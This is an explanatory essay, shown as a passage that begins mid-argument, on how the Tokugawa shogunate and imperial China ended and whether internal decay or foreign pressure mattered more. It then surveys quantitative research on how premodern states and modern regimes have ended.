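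The young shogun Iemochi died during the campaign and Emperor Komei died five months later. Yoshinobu, who had lost the succession dispute in 1858, became shogun and sped up military reforms with French help. Cullen thinks his push to control the revenue from Osaka's coming opening to foreign trade helped turn Satsuma against him. In November 1867 Yoshinobu offered to return political authority to the emperor, writing that growing contact with foreign countries made it hard to keep order unless the court took charge. He probably expected to lead whatever council replaced him. In January 1868 troops from Satsuma and its allies seized the palace and proclaimed imperial rule, then defeated Yoshinobu's army outside Kyoto. Edo surrendered that spring, and the last of his supporters gave up in the north in June 1869. Romanchev (2024) observes that the weapons imported in large numbers to repel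 foreigners were used in a civil war instead.

### Decay at home or pressure from abroad?

Historians who stress internal causes point first to debt. The domains owed large sums to the merchants of Osaka, and Satsuma's debt reached about five million ryo before its officials announced in the 1830s that they would repay it over 250 years. Lords who were short of money "borrowed" part of their retainers' stipends and seldom repaid it, which left many samurai poor. A famine in the 1830s killed large numbers of people. In 1837 Oshio Heihachiro, a former police official, led a rising in Osaka, promising to execute corrupt officials and rich merchants and share out their rice. The shogunate's reforms of 1841 to 1843 collapsed when lords refused to give up land near Edo and Osaka.

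Cullen accepts that the government was short of money but denies that the country was in growing crisis before 1868. He describes a prosperous economy and a fixed revenue system that the settlement of 1600 had made almost impossible to change. The gloomy writings that historians quote came mostly from samurai, a small minority aggrieved about their own incomes. Oshio's rising lasted about a day, and no domain joined it. Peasants protested often, but generally to get their taxes reduced. The shortage of money still matters, because a ruler who could not tax the domains could not build an army capable of controlling them. Skocpol's account of France centers on a similar weakness, though the French crown could tax its peasants throughout the kingdom.

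Albert Craig's *Chōshū in the Meiji Restoration* (1961) gives evidence that the old order fell because some of its parts were still in excellent condition, which also complicates any simple story of decay. Craig found that Chōshū was effective in the 1860s because it had large financial reserves and loyal, disciplined samurai.

The first argument for outside pressure is timing. The shogunate had lasted 250 years when Perry arrived in 1853, and it fell within fifteen years. Suppose it faced only internal dangers, which gave it a 1 in 250 chance of ending each year, a rate consistent with its long survival. The chance of its ending within those fifteen years would then be only about 6%. If internal dangers had already raised the annual chance to 1 in 30, the fifteen-year chance would be about 40%, and the timing would prove little. Anyone who thinks the shogunate was collapsing anyway therefore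 has to show that it had become far more fragile by 1850, and the failed Osaka rising is poor evidence of that.

The issues in dispute are stronger evidence for the role of outside pressure than the timing of the crisis is. Nearly every dispute after 1853 concerned foreigners: the treaties, the emperor's consent to them, the date for expulsion and the profits from Osaka's trade. W. G. Beasley, in *The Meiji Restoration* (1972), called the outcome a nationalist revolution. In his account, social and economic change influenced who took part, but they acted in response to the foreign threat.

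Mark Ravina's *To Stand with the Nations of the World* (2017) complicates both explanations. According to Huffman's (2019) review, Ravina considers Perry's visit a smaller immediate shock than older accounts suggest, and the late shogunate a vigorous government that anticipated many of its successors' reforms. Ravina blames its fall on a failure to grasp the rules of Western diplomacy, which recognised a single sovereign with full authority over a clearly bounded territory. East Asian diplomacy had tolerated vague borders and indirect rule. The Ryukyu kingdom, for example, paid tribute to China while under Satsuma's control. In another review, Dresner (2022) sums up Ravina's verdict on the shogunate as a success "until it was not". Huffman objects that the emphasis on political ideas obscures the role of strategy and power.

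Research since 2020 has emphasised arms and world markets. Fuess, in Hellyer and Fuess's *The Meiji Restoration* (2020), shows that demand for weapons in the 1860s exceeded demand for any other import, and that Western merchants supplied several sides at once. Howell (2023), in *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition*, argues that new weapons and military reorganisation helped to speed the shogunate's collapse. Putting commoners in rifle units also undercut the hereditary warriors whom the system existed to support, so the regime's efforts to defend itself endangered it even when they worked.

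### If no foreigners had come before 1900

Without foreign arrivals in 1853, the shogunate would have needed to survive another 47 years to reach 1900. If its risk of internal collapse was 1 in 250 a year, its chance of doing so was about 83%. A yearly risk of 1 in 83 would still have given it a 57% chance, though a risk that high fits the record poorly, since only one such government in twenty would have lasted the 250 years to 1853. These estimates are probably too high, because historians chose the shogunate as an example for its long survival. If the troubles of the 1830s had raised the yearly risk to 1 in 30, the chance of reaching 1900 falls to 21%. Nothing in the record of the 1840s suggests a risk that high, so survival in some form looks more likely than not. The shogun might well have lost ground gradually to richer domains, but Satsuma and Choshu, which distrusted each other until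 1866, would have had little reason to combine.

It is also unrealistic to assume that Japan could have kept foreigners away until 1900. British, Russian and American ships were already in the region, the Opium War had opened Chinese ports, and steamships needed coal. If the foreigners had stayed away until then, Japan would have faced steel battleships with weapons not much better than those of 1600. Caplan's argument that isolated regimes fall further behind each year applies here, although the shoguns were conservative rather than totalitarian and Japan was far from stagnant in other ways. Isolation kept foreign interference low for two centuries but made its return more dangerous.

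### Why the blow came from inside Japan

Western governments wanted to trade with Japan, and conquering a populous, mountainous country would have cost far more than the trade was worth. Their treaties were with the shogun, so they had some interest in keeping him in office, and France helped him. Their presence weakened him mainly by shifting the balance of power between him and his lords.

The large domains were close to being states, with their own armies, officials and revenue, so a lord who wanted rifles could order them himself. The shogun's old advantage had depended on keeping foreign arms and money from the lords, and it disappeared once merchants in Nagasaki would sell to anyone who could pay. Hoya lists about 6,600 guns that Satsuma alone bought there around 1867, many for 10 to 30 ryo each. This was the alliance between foreigners and discontented lords that the rules of the 1630s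 were meant to prevent, although the foreigners were mostly selling goods rather than sponsoring the lords.

The shogun's full title meant "barbarian-subduing general", so giving way to foreigners damaged his claim to rule in a way that a bad harvest did not. His opponents could appeal to the emperor, whose authority was older than the shogunate's, without having to found a new dynasty. Many lords were unwilling to help punish Choshu because a war among Japanese seemed reckless while foreign fleets were nearby.

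Japan's internal and external hazards were therefore closely linked. Limits on foreign contact had kept the lords weak, so the internal hazard stayed low only while the external one did. The lords' independence also made foreign pressure fatal at a level that a more centralised government might have survived. A dataset that sorts endings by who did the fighting would record a civil war and miss the role of foreign pressure.

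### What survived the change of regime

Japan kept its independence and its territory, and the imperial family kept the throne. Yoshinobu lived quietly until 1913. The new government acted in the name of the teenage Emperor Meiji and at first consisted largely of samurai from Satsuma, Choshu and a few other domains. Many had come to power by denouncing the treaties, yet they kept them. Cullen explains that missions to the West had convinced them they could not undo the treaties by force, so they adopted Western-style courts and laws to persuade foreigners to give up their legal privileges. The last of those privileges ended in 1899.

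The new government dismantled the Tokugawa social order within a decade of the regime's fall. It abolished the domains in 1871 and met almost no resistance from the lords. It introduced conscription in 1873, and in 1876 it barred samurai from wearing swords in public and ended their stipends. Leaders presented much of this as restoration, and Ravina notes they described the modern draft as a return to ancient ways. In 1877 samurai in Satsuma rebelled. The conscript army defeated them in about eight months, leaving no domain with an army through which foreign pressure could again bring down a government.

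## Did outside pressure end imperial China?

Foreign armies destroyed several Chinese dynasties, and each time the imperial order survived. It ended in February 1912, when the last Qing emperor abdicated, although no foreign power was trying to remove him. The reasons dynasties fell are therefore a poor guide to why the imperial order ended.

The imperial order dates from 221 BCE, when the king of Qin defeated his last rival and took the new title of emperor. He governed through appointed officials instead of hereditary lords, and most later dynasties did the same. They added a common education in the Confucian classics and, for more than 1,300 years, written examinations that selected many officials. China was often divided under this order. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, count 1,008 years of single rule between the start of the first century CE and 1800,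 a little over half. In the remaining years several courts shared the country, and their rulers often claimed the title of emperor.

### How the dynasties ended

| Dynasty | Ruled | Immediate cause of its end | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin | 221–206 BCE | Revolts after the founder's death | Rebellion |
| Western Han | 202 BCE–9 CE | Wang Mang, a nephew of the dowager empress, took the throne | Coup |
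| Xin | 9–23 | Rebels killed Wang Mang | Rebellion |
| Eastern Han | 25–220 | Revolts left power with generals, and the son of one deposed the emperor | Rebellion, then coup |
| Western Jin | 266–316 | Princes fought each other, then a Xiongnu-led army took both capitals | Civil war, then conquest |
| Sui | 581–618 | Revolts spread and the emperor's own officers killed him | Rebellion and coup |
| Tang | 618–907 | A great rebellion left warlords in control, and one took the throne | Rebellion, then coup |
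| Northern Song | 960–1127 | Jurchens from Manchuria captured the capital | Conquest |
| Jurchen Jin | 1115–1234 | Mongols, with Song help | Conquest |
| Southern Song | 1127–1279 | Mongols | Conquest |
| Yuan (Mongol) | 1271–1368 | Chinese rebels drove the court back to the steppe | Rebellion |
| Ming | 1368–1644 | Chinese rebels took Beijing, and the Manchus drove them out | Rebellion, then conquest |
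| Qing (Manchu) | 1644–1912 | Soldiers mutinied, provinces seceded and a general negotiated the abdication | Rebellion and negotiation |

Conquerors from the north ended three of these thirteen dynasties outright and finished off two more that civil war or rebellion had already broken. Rebels, ministers or generals inside the empire ended the other eight.

The immediate cause of a dynasty's fall can hide an earlier one. The Sui emperor faced revolts largely because he had lost armies in failed invasions of Korea. Ko and colleagues trace the fall of the Xin to a costly campaign against nomads, combined with floods along the Yellow River. The Ming had been fighting the Manchus since 1618 and had raised land taxes several times to pay for the war. Drought and famine struck the north-west around 1630, and a rebel army under Li Zicheng grew there until it took Beijing in April 1644 and the last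 Ming emperor hanged himself. A Ming general guarding the Great Wall then joined the Manchus against Li, and they had taken Beijing by June. Historians could therefore attribute the Ming collapse to rebellion, conquest, famine or bankruptcy.

### Why conquerors kept the system

The Manchus probably numbered well under a million when they conquered a country of more than 100 million, and they wanted its revenue. Collecting taxes from that many farmers required land registers, clerks and magistrates, and Chinese officials already knew how to run such a system. Earlier, around 1230, some Mongol nobles had proposed turning the farmland of north China into pasture. Yelü Chucai, an adviser who had served the Jurchen Jin, persuaded the khan that taxing the farmers would bring in far more revenue. The khan's nephew Kublai later took a Chinese dynastic name and ruled through Chinese-style ministries.

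The Manchus began copying Chinese institutions before they conquered China, setting up six ministries on the Ming model in 1631. In 1646, two years after taking Beijing, they held the highest civil service examinations. They also claimed the Mandate of Heaven, the doctrine that Heaven entrusts the empire to a ruler and withdraws it if he fails to protect his people. This doctrine made it easy for a conqueror to fit in, because a dynasty that lost the throne was thought to have lost Heaven's favour. Its fall therefore cast no doubt on the office of emperor, and a scholar could serve the new rulers without giving up his beliefs or his career.

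Foreign conquerors changed some Chinese institutions and customs. The Mongols held no civil service examinations until 1315 and reserved many senior posts for Mongols and Central Asians. The Manchus forced Chinese men to wear their hair in a queue and kept their own people in separate garrisons. But neither people brought a better way of governing farmers, so Chinese officials had no reason to make the demoralising comparison with outsiders that Caplan thinks undid the Soviet leadership.

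### The steppe frontier

Ko and colleagues explain that the northern threat never went away because nomad cavalry could outrun Chinese infantry and the nomads had no towns for a Chinese army to capture. When the nomads were losing, they could move their herds out of reach. China faced an average of about 2.5 nomadic attacks a decade between 220 BCE and 1839.

The timing of the attacks depended partly on the weather. *Climate Shocks and Sino-nomadic Conflict* (Bai and Kung, 2011) covers more than two thousand years and finds that incursions rose when there was less rain and fell when there was more. Drought killed the herds, and the nomads went south for food. Bad weather did not have the same effect on every neighbour. *Climate Shocks, Political Institutions, and Nomadic Invasions in Early Modern East Asia* (Yin, 2020) argues that centralised nomadic societies were more likely to respond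 to hardship with an attack because they could mobilise for organised plunder.

Chen (2015), in *Climate shocks, dynastic cycles and nomadic conquests*, studied conquests, which are much rarer than raids. He found that drought made conquest more likely, as did the age of the Chinese dynasty. Chen takes age as a sign of weakness. If he is right, the risk of conquest grew as a dynasty decayed internally, but neighbours may also have had more time to organise against an older dynasty.

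The same threat may have helped hold the empire together. Ko and colleagues model a continent as a line with people spread evenly along it. An invader attacks one end, and the damage falls with distance. Each government chooses where to put its capital and how large an army to keep. The army's strength also falls with distance from the capital, and its cost rises with the square of its size. If a government leaves too many people unprotected, they revolt.

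If two equal states share the line and the invader comes only from the left, the left-hand state pays for all the defence out of half the taxes, while also competing with its neighbour for territory. A single empire could pay for the same army out of all the taxes, so it can survive an invader who would bankrupt the left-hand state. If invaders come from both ends, an empire has to defend two distant frontiers from one centre, and two states may defend them better. Ko and colleagues think China resembles the case with invaders from one end, and Europe, which faced Vikings, Magyars and Muslim armies from different directions, resembles the case with invaders from both.

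Ko and colleagues tested whether nomadic attacks predicted unity, meaning rule by a single government, across 203 decades of Chinese history. Each additional attack was associated with a 1.2-point fall in the probability of unity in the same decade and a 2-point rise in the next. Because unity in one decade makes unity in later decades more likely, the effects build up, and a lasting increase of one attack per decade would raise the long-run probability by 6.3 percentage points, or 8.3 by a second method. A third method, which uses droughts and floods to isolate the effect of the attacks, gives 20.4 points, but they distrust it because climate could have affected unity in other ways.

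These are correlations between slow-moving series, and Chinese unity has other explanations. In *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues find in a simulation that terrain alone is sufficient but not necessary for unity. Ko and colleagues concede that their model can't explain why periods of division became much shorter after 1300, and suggest that the examinations had by then weakened the great local families. Still, the evidence fits the idea that steppe attacks endangered each dynasty while giving China's regions a reason to reunite under the next one.

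In the eighteenth century, Russian expansion cut off the nomads' retreat, and in 1755 the Qing conquered the Zunghar khanate, the last major nomadic empire. Real military spending then fell steadily until the 1850s. Taxes were already low. In 1780 the state collected about 9 grams of silver per person, compared with 172 in England and an average of 77 in Europe. Sng and Moriguchi, in *Asia's Little Divergence*, attribute the low taxes to China's size. An emperor could not watch distant officials closely enough to stop them from extorting money from taxpayers, so he kept taxes low and government small. This policy was workable until British warships came to the coast in 1840.

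### Testing explanations for the Qing collapse

Wars with foreigners are one of several possible causes of the Qing's fall. Orlandi, Hoyer and colleagues (2023), in *Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China*, compared them with drought, famine and pressures inside Chinese society. They used structural-demographic theory, which holds that population growth slowly makes a state unstable by impoverishing ordinary people, producing more educated candidates than there are posts, and raising the state's costs faster than its income. The theory treats events such as famines and lost wars as triggers that release pressure that has already built up.

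The political stress index combines the three:

political stress = mass pressure × elite pressure × fiscal pressure

| Component | How Orlandi and colleagues measure it | What happened under the Qing |
|---|---|---|
| Mass pressure | Inverse of farmland per person | Population grew from about 125 million in 1700 to over 400 million in 1850, while farmland hardly increased |
| Elite pressure | Inverse of top examination degrees awarded per person | 6.2% of candidates passed the metropolitan examination in 1691 and 3.5% in 1850 |
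| Fiscal pressure | Deficit relative to revenue | Revenue generally exceeded spending until 1840, after which costs soared |

They multiply the components because they think each makes the others more dangerous. Hungry peasants are a greater threat if there are frustrated scholars to lead them, and both are a greater threat if the state can't pay its soldiers. The Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864, in which more than 20 million people died, had all three elements. Its leader, Hong Xiuquan, had failed the civil examinations four times, and his cousin and fellow leader Hong Rengan had failed five times. Putting down the rebellion cost the government more than 290 million taels of silver (a tael is a little over an ounce).

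To measure instability, Orlandi and colleagues listed 57 internal conflicts and added up the years of conflict in each decade, counting simultaneous rebellions separately. They treated 55 foreign wars the same way and took droughts and famines from a database of historical climate records. They filled gaps by interpolation, which gave them 28 estimates of each variable between 1640 and 1910.

The stress index alone accounts for about half the variation in internal war from decade to decade (adjusted R² = 0.5, p = 0.00002). Foreign wars, droughts and famines have no significant relationship with internal war, either in the same decade or ten years later. In the test with a ten-year lag, the only significant predictors are the index and the amount of internal war in the previous decade. Orlandi and colleagues conclude that neither foreign incursions nor ecological disasters were enough on their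 own to bring down the Qing.

The history supports them on disasters. The Qing survived a major drought in the 1720s with little unrest, and a famine that killed an estimated 9 to 13 million people in the late 1870s did not topple them either. Their evidence on foreign wars is much weaker, because the test counts years of war without regard to the result. A year of the 1750s campaigns, in which the Qing conquered vast territories, counts the same as a year of the Opium War, in which they lost Hong Kong and control over their own trade. A measure of outside pressure should distinguish these, perhaps by using territory lost, money paid or the distance of foreign troops from Beijing.

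The index also includes some of the pressure from foreigners. Orlandi and colleagues say that unsuccessful wars after 1830 did much to raise fiscal pressure, and the indemnities count as spending. When the index outperforms foreign wars as a predictor, it does so partly because it includes the cost of those wars. Rebellions are expensive too, so internal war raises the index that is supposed to predict it. The ten-year lag reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since large rebellions often continued from one decade into the next. The sample of 28 observations is also small, given that several of the series rise together over the nineteenth century.

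The outcome tested also differs from the event in the title. The index peaked in the 1840s, and the worst fighting came in the next three decades, which the Qing survived. By 1911 the pressure had eased somewhat because war had reduced the population and the court had created more posts. The tests therefore explain the great rebellions better than the abdication. Orlandi and colleagues rely on narrative to explain the collapse, arguing that military defeats contributed significantly and that the arrival of powerful foreign rivals was one challenge too many. Foreign pressure may have been necessary even if it was not sufficient by itself, and their statistics do not show that the Qing would have fallen in 1911 without it.

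### A rival model of the state

The Treaty of Nanjing, which ended the Opium War in 1842, opened five ports to British trade and residence. Later treaties extended similar rights to other powers, took away China's control of its tariffs and exempted foreigners from Chinese courts. In 1860 British and French troops entered Beijing and burned the emperor's summer palace, but Britain and France did not try to replace him. Like the powers that had treaties with the shogun in Japan, they had an interest in the survival of a government that had signed their terms, and they helped it defeat the Taiping rebels.

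Earlier conquerors had taken the throne and adopted the imperial system, but the Europeans brought an alternative to it without taking the throne. Their states taxed, borrowed, trained armies and taught children in ways that produced more power. The treaties gave that alternative a permanent presence in China. They let Protestant missionaries first into the ports and then into the interior, and Bai and Kung (2014), in *Diffusing Knowledge While Spreading God's Message*, found records of a missionary presence in more than 94% of counties by 1920. Fewer than one Chinese in a thousand converted, but the mission schools taught mathematics, astronomy, geography and English, none of which helped a candidate pass examinations on the classics. Foreign ideas also influenced the largest of the "internal" wars, the Taiping Rebellion, whose leader, Hong Xiuquan, built his creed partly on a Protestant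 tract.

The court first responded, from the 1860s, by buying or building Western weapons while keeping its existing institutions. Officials founded arsenals, shipyards and language schools. But many of their colleagues and much of the public resented anything foreign, and in 1877 the authorities tore up China's first working railway.

Then in 1894–95 China lost a war to Japan, which had copied Western institutions as well as Western guns. This was a stronger argument for reform than defeat by Europeans had been, because Japan was a smaller neighbour that had long borrowed from China. Scholars who were in Beijing for the civil service examinations petitioned against the peace and for reform, so Japan's example had now influenced the class on which the imperial order depended. In 1898 the young emperor backed a group of reformers for about a hundred days, until the dowager empress Cixi stopped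 them.

In the peace settlement, China also gave up Taiwan and agreed to pay an indemnity of 200 million taels of silver. In 1900 Cixi's court supported the Boxers, a movement that attacked missionaries and Chinese Christians in the north, and declared war on the foreign powers. Officials in the south ignored the declaration and agreed to protect foreigners in their provinces. Eight powers sent troops to Beijing and imposed a second indemnity of £67 million, or 450 million taels, payable over 39 years. That was more than four times the government's reported income of 105 million taels in 1903.

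### Why the same threat divided China and united Japan

The disobedience of the southern officials in 1900 was part of a longer shift of power from Beijing to the provinces. *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018) attributes this shift to China's size. Its model adapts the line that Ko and colleagues used. A state's strength still falls with distance from its centre, but the line can be long, to represent China, or short, to represent Japan.

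Before 1840 China's serious enemies came from the north, so one centre near the northern frontier could deal with them. Afterwards China faced Russia by land and the naval powers by sea. In 1858, while fighting Britain and France, it gave up about 600,000 square kilometres to Russia to avoid a second war. In 1874 senior officials argued over whether to spend on the land frontier or the coast. Japan, by contrast, was small enough for one government to defend against attack from any direction, and too poor to maintain a separate army in each domain.

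Koyama and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. China has a length of 18, for its eighteen core provinces, and Japan has a length of 2, for its two main regions. The table shows the government's balance, calculated from their formulas as taxes minus the cost of defence. A negative balance means collapse.

| Territory and threats | Balance with one centre | Combined balance with two centres |
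|---|---|---|
| China, northern threat of 20 | +136 | +126 |
| China, northern threat of 20 and coastal threat of 5 | −465 | +125 |
| Japan, no threat | +10 | 0 |
| Japan, threat of 5 from each side | +3 | −2 |

A modest new threat on the coast ruins a centralised China because its single government must now be strong enough to reach both ends of a long territory. Two regional governments would be barely affected. In Japan, a single government does better, because two would duplicate costs that one could bear.

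The Qing moved in the direction the model implies. During the Taiping Rebellion, the court let provincial leaders raise armies and collect a new tax on goods in transit, and these leaders kept much of their autonomy afterwards. Two provincial governors-general took charge of coastal defence and much of foreign affairs. Chinese commanders replaced some Manchu governors-general, and the Manchu share fell from 36% before the rebellion to 27% after it, according to Orlandi and colleagues.

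Reform was harder for the same reason. Koyama and colleagues assume that a government can push through unpopular changes only where it has some local power. A small state that has armed itself against invaders already has power everywhere, while a large one must first build it in the interior. This helps explain why Japan in the 1870s could crush peasant revolts against its new schools and taxes, while the Qing often gave way to local protest.

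The model shows how size could matter but not how much it did, because the deficit in the table depends on the numbers chosen, especially how quickly strength fades with distance. It also ignores who the rulers were. The Qing court had reasons to fear giving power to Chinese governors that a Chinese dynasty might not have had. Railways and telegraphs would have made distance less of an obstacle, but Beijing was slow to build them.

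### The end of the examinations and the revolution

After the Boxer disaster the court adopted most of what it had rejected in 1898. From 1901 it set up new ministries, modern schools and an army trained on foreign lines, and in 1909 it added elected provincial assemblies. In September 1905 it abolished the civil service examinations, because families would not send their sons to the new schools while the old route to office remained open.

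The examinations had given educated men in every district a reason to support the dynasty. Quotas fixed how many candidates from each prefecture could pass the entry level, so some places lost more than others when the system ended. Bai and Jia (2016), in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, compared 262 prefectures and found that those with higher quotas per person produced more revolutionaries after the abolition and more uprisings in 1911. The quotas had little or no such effect before the abolition, which supports linking the difference to the abolition itself. Students who had been to Japan also contributed to the revolution. Because the whole country lost the examinations at once, the comparison can show where the abolition hurt the dynasty but not whether a revolution would have happened without it.

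The final crisis began in 1911, when the government decided to nationalise local railways and finance them with foreign loans, and investors in Sichuan province protested. While the court was suppressing the protests, soldiers of the new army in the city of Wuchang mutinied on 10 October. The provincial assemblies took the opportunity, and within two months most of the core provinces had declared independence. The foreign powers stayed neutral. Yuan Shikai, the general the court had recalled to save it, negotiated the abdication and became president.

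Nearly every part of this crisis came from an attempt to compete with foreigners: the army that mutinied, the assemblies that seceded, the railway loans, and the scholars left without examinations to sit. Even without foreigners, the Qing might well have fallen in the same century, perhaps to the Taiping, because they had real internal weaknesses and had already lasted about as long as the Ming and the Tang. But the office of emperor is much less likely to have fallen with them. After each of the twelve earlier endings in the table, China still had at least one emperor or soon got one. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule for such runs, gives a 1 in 14 chance that the next ending would break the pattern. That figure is only rough, because the dynasties are not independent trials, but the thirteenth ending still needs an explanation. The best candidate is that educated Chinese had seen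 other ways to run a powerful state.

Two failed attempts to restore the throne support this. Yuan Shikai proclaimed himself emperor at the end of 1915. Like the founders of earlier dynasties, he had the strongest army in the country behind him, but provinces rebelled, his own generals deserted him, and he gave up the title in March 1916. In July 1917 another general put the last Qing emperor, then eleven years old, back on the throne for twelve days.

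## How have states and regimes usually ended?

Tokugawa Japan and imperial China are famous partly because they lasted so long, so they are poor guides to how most governments end. Researchers have counted endings across hundreds of premodern states and nearly two thousand modern regimes. If one simulation is right, neighbours absorbed most of the premodern states. Neighbours ended only a minority of the modern regimes, where coups and changes steered by the rulers were more common.

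### Do states weaken with age?

The premodern evidence comes largely from *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2023), which found that a state's risk of ending rises for about two centuries and then levels off. The study covered hundreds of premodern states, some of them from a collection described in Kemp's *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*. It estimated the hazard rate, the risk of ending among states that have survived so far, separately for each age. For example, if 200 states reach their hundredth year and 20 of them end in the following decade, the risk at that age is 10% a decade.

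The risk that a state will end levels off as it ages, which allows a few states to last for millennia, whereas a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, so few people live past 100. According to Washington State University, the pattern for states was similar in Europe, the early Americas and China, but Chinese dynasties had an upper limit of around 300 years. A flat risk should let an occasional dynasty last far longer, but with so few major dynasties, the limit may be due to chance.

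Invaders have no particular reason to prefer a 200-year-old state to a younger one, so a risk of ending that rises with age suggests that something inside the state changes. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that let elites extract wealth from everyone else as possible causes. In their view, a conquest or drought is only the immediate cause of a state's end, and the state's resilience determines whether it survives such a shock.

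The curve has other possible explanations. Short-lived states leave fewer traces, and if historians have missed many of them, young states look safer than they were. The flat stretch could appear because fragile states die early. The survivors are sturdier, so the average risk can level off even while each of them keeps getting weaker. Either way, the risk does not fall towards zero with age, as it would have to for a state to become permanent simply by lasting. The University of Exeter reports that some societies survived crises and lived much longer, but had to reinvent themselves, so it is doubtful that the same order survived.

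### Why the largest empires collapsed from within

*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World* (Bennett, 2022) describes a simulation that shows who ended each state, which a survival curve doesn't. The simulation divides Africa, Europe and Asia into regions of about 25,000 square kilometres and runs from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE in two-year steps. Each state has farmers and a small class of warriors, and it can annex a region if it can bring 20% more warriors there than the occupier can. Distance limits a state's reach because an army far from its base needs supply officers, who need supplies of their own.

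In Bennett's simulation, a state's warriors keep multiplying after it can no longer expand. Once their number reaches 85% of what the land in any one region can support, the state splits in two and the halves fight a civil war. Bennett adds steppe nomads, whose raids push nearby states to improve their armies and so to grow. Over 32 runs, the simulation accounted for 73% of the variation in where large states stood over three thousand years.

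About 30% of the simulated states ended through this kind of internal collapse, and growing neighbours annexed the other 70%. All the largest empires, however, collapsed internally. Few rivals can gather enough warriors to beat a very large state, so it lasts long enough for its own warrior class to outgrow the land. A small state usually meets a stronger neighbour before that happens.

Conquest does little to postpone that crisis. New land on the frontier supports the warriors who live there, but most warriors in the crowded old core stay there. Bennett's simulation could match the historical number of states only if no more than 0.01% of the elite moved each year, so his largest empires did not last proportionally longer. States that started small on an empty plain took about 500 years to collapse, while their successors took only about 200 because they began with larger populations.

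The 200-year figure is close to the age at which the risk levels off in the survival data, but Bennett chose several of his values to fit the historical record, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. He also wrote internal collapse into the rules. The simulation shows that such a rule, combined with geography and war, can reproduce much of the record, but it can't show that large empires had to collapse.

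Bennett's simulation also leaves out nomads who conquered and ruled farming states, as the Mongols did in China, so its large empires are too safe from outsiders. Conquerors ended or finished off five of the thirteen Chinese dynasties discussed earlier. For Europe after 500 CE, the simulation produces a few very large states where there were actually many smaller ones.

### How modern regimes ended

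Djuve and colleagues assigned a main cause of ending, from thirteen possibilities, to each of about 1,900 regimes in the period since 1789. Military coups and coups by other insiders were together the most common cause. Changes guided by the rulers themselves, such as turning a monarchy into a republic or granting a colony self-rule, came close behind. Among the individual causes, interstate war ranked fourth, after military coups and two kinds of guided change, and foreign intervention short of war ranked fifth.

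Djuve and colleagues rank the causes without giving exact shares, but the ranking puts limits on those shares. About 173 of the regimes, or 9%, still existed at the end of 2016. Defeat in interstate war ended more than 9% of regimes, and foreign intervention ended fewer. Since three other causes were more common than war, war and intervention together can't account for more than about 30%.

Their timelines for five countries show how much the share varies from place to place.

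| Country | Record begins | Regime endings | Mainly through interstate war or foreign intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia | 1730 | 17 | 7 |
| France | 1768 | 12 | 4 |
| China | 1722 | 18 | 4 |
| Mexico | 1784 | 41 | 2 |
| Russia | 1762 | 8 | 0 |

Together, these account for 17 of the 96 endings, or 18%. Serbia was a small country among empires. Mexico's regimes mostly fell to other Mexicans, often within a year or two. France's four external endings were the defeats of Napoleon and Napoleon III, the German conquest of 1940 and the Allied liberation of 1944.

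These shares depend heavily on what counts as an ending. Djuve and colleagues count a new regime when a country with contested elections extends the vote from men to all adults, though that is not much of a defeat for the old one. They also give equal weight to the Tokugawa shogunate, which they date from 1615, and to a Bolivian general who ruled for sixteen days in 1979. Without France's three guided changes and Louis-Napoleon's 1851 coup against his own republic, eight forcible endings remain, and foreign armies caused half of them.

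Endings through war came in waves, with the largest peaks around the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic wars and at the end of the Second World War, and smaller ones in the 1860s and 1870s and after the First World War. Between 1880 and 1914, only 1% to 5% of regimes of all kinds ended each year. About 20% ended in 1848, the year of Europe's revolutions, and the rate was nearly as high just after each world war. A regime faces about as much risk in one year at 20% as in seven years at 3%. Its average risk of ending in peacetime is therefore a poor guide to its chance of surviving a century that includes a general war.

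Rulers themselves have led more than half of all regime changes in the quieter period since the mid-1990s, according to *Regime Transitions Revisited* (Djuve 2021). Some of these changes made a country more democratic, but others concentrated power in one person, as Alexander Lukashenko's constitutional changes did in Belarus in 1996. A political order can end this way even without foreign enemies or rebels.

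Defeat in war also had different predictors from the domestic causes. Poor countries were much more likely to lose their regimes to uprisings, and half-democratic countries to coups and guided change, but neither poverty nor half-democracy strongly predicted defeat. This gives some support for treating internal and external risks as separate, but the evidence is thin because national income is a crude measure of how well a government can defend itself.

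The main count of dictatorships after the Second World War is *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, which identifies 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Half lasted less than about 14 years. The paper counts invasions, coups, uprisings and insurgencies together as "coerced" endings, so it gives no separate share for regimes ended by outsiders. Coercion ended more than 80% of personalist dictatorships, in which one man controls policy and appointments, and more than 60% of those run by a dominant party. Military juntas more often negotiated an end to their rule.

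Juntas were the least durable regimes despite their control of the army. About 13% of them ended each year, compared with 2% of monarchies. At constant rates, juntas would last about 8 years on average and monarchies about 50.

The kind of regime also affects how much danger comes from abroad. *Military Rule* (Geddes, Frantz and Wright 2014) reports that officers who ruled alone started more international wars than juntas or civilian dictators did, and were removed more often by invasion, insurgency or popular uprising. One proposed reason is that personalist dictators fear what will happen if they lose power, so they have less to lose by gambling on a war. Among those who lost power, 69% faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37% of dominant-party leaders. Some of the apparently external danger therefore comes from the regime itself, as it did with Hitler.

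### The decline of conquest

A state can survive the fall of its regime. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, and most states that have disappeared since then were eliminated by force. Such deaths have almost stopped since 1945. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but a coalition led by the United States restored Kuwait's independence seven months later.

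Fazal thinks geography explains much of the earlier pattern. The states most likely to die were buffers between two rivals, each of which feared that the other would take the territory first. Prussia, Russia and Austria divided Poland in this way in the eighteenth century. For the period since 1945, she credits a norm against conquest that the United States promoted and enforced. Other scholars point to nuclear weapons, to nationalism, which makes occupied people harder to govern, or to the declining value of land compared with trade and skills. These explanations are hard to separate because the changes all came within a few decades.

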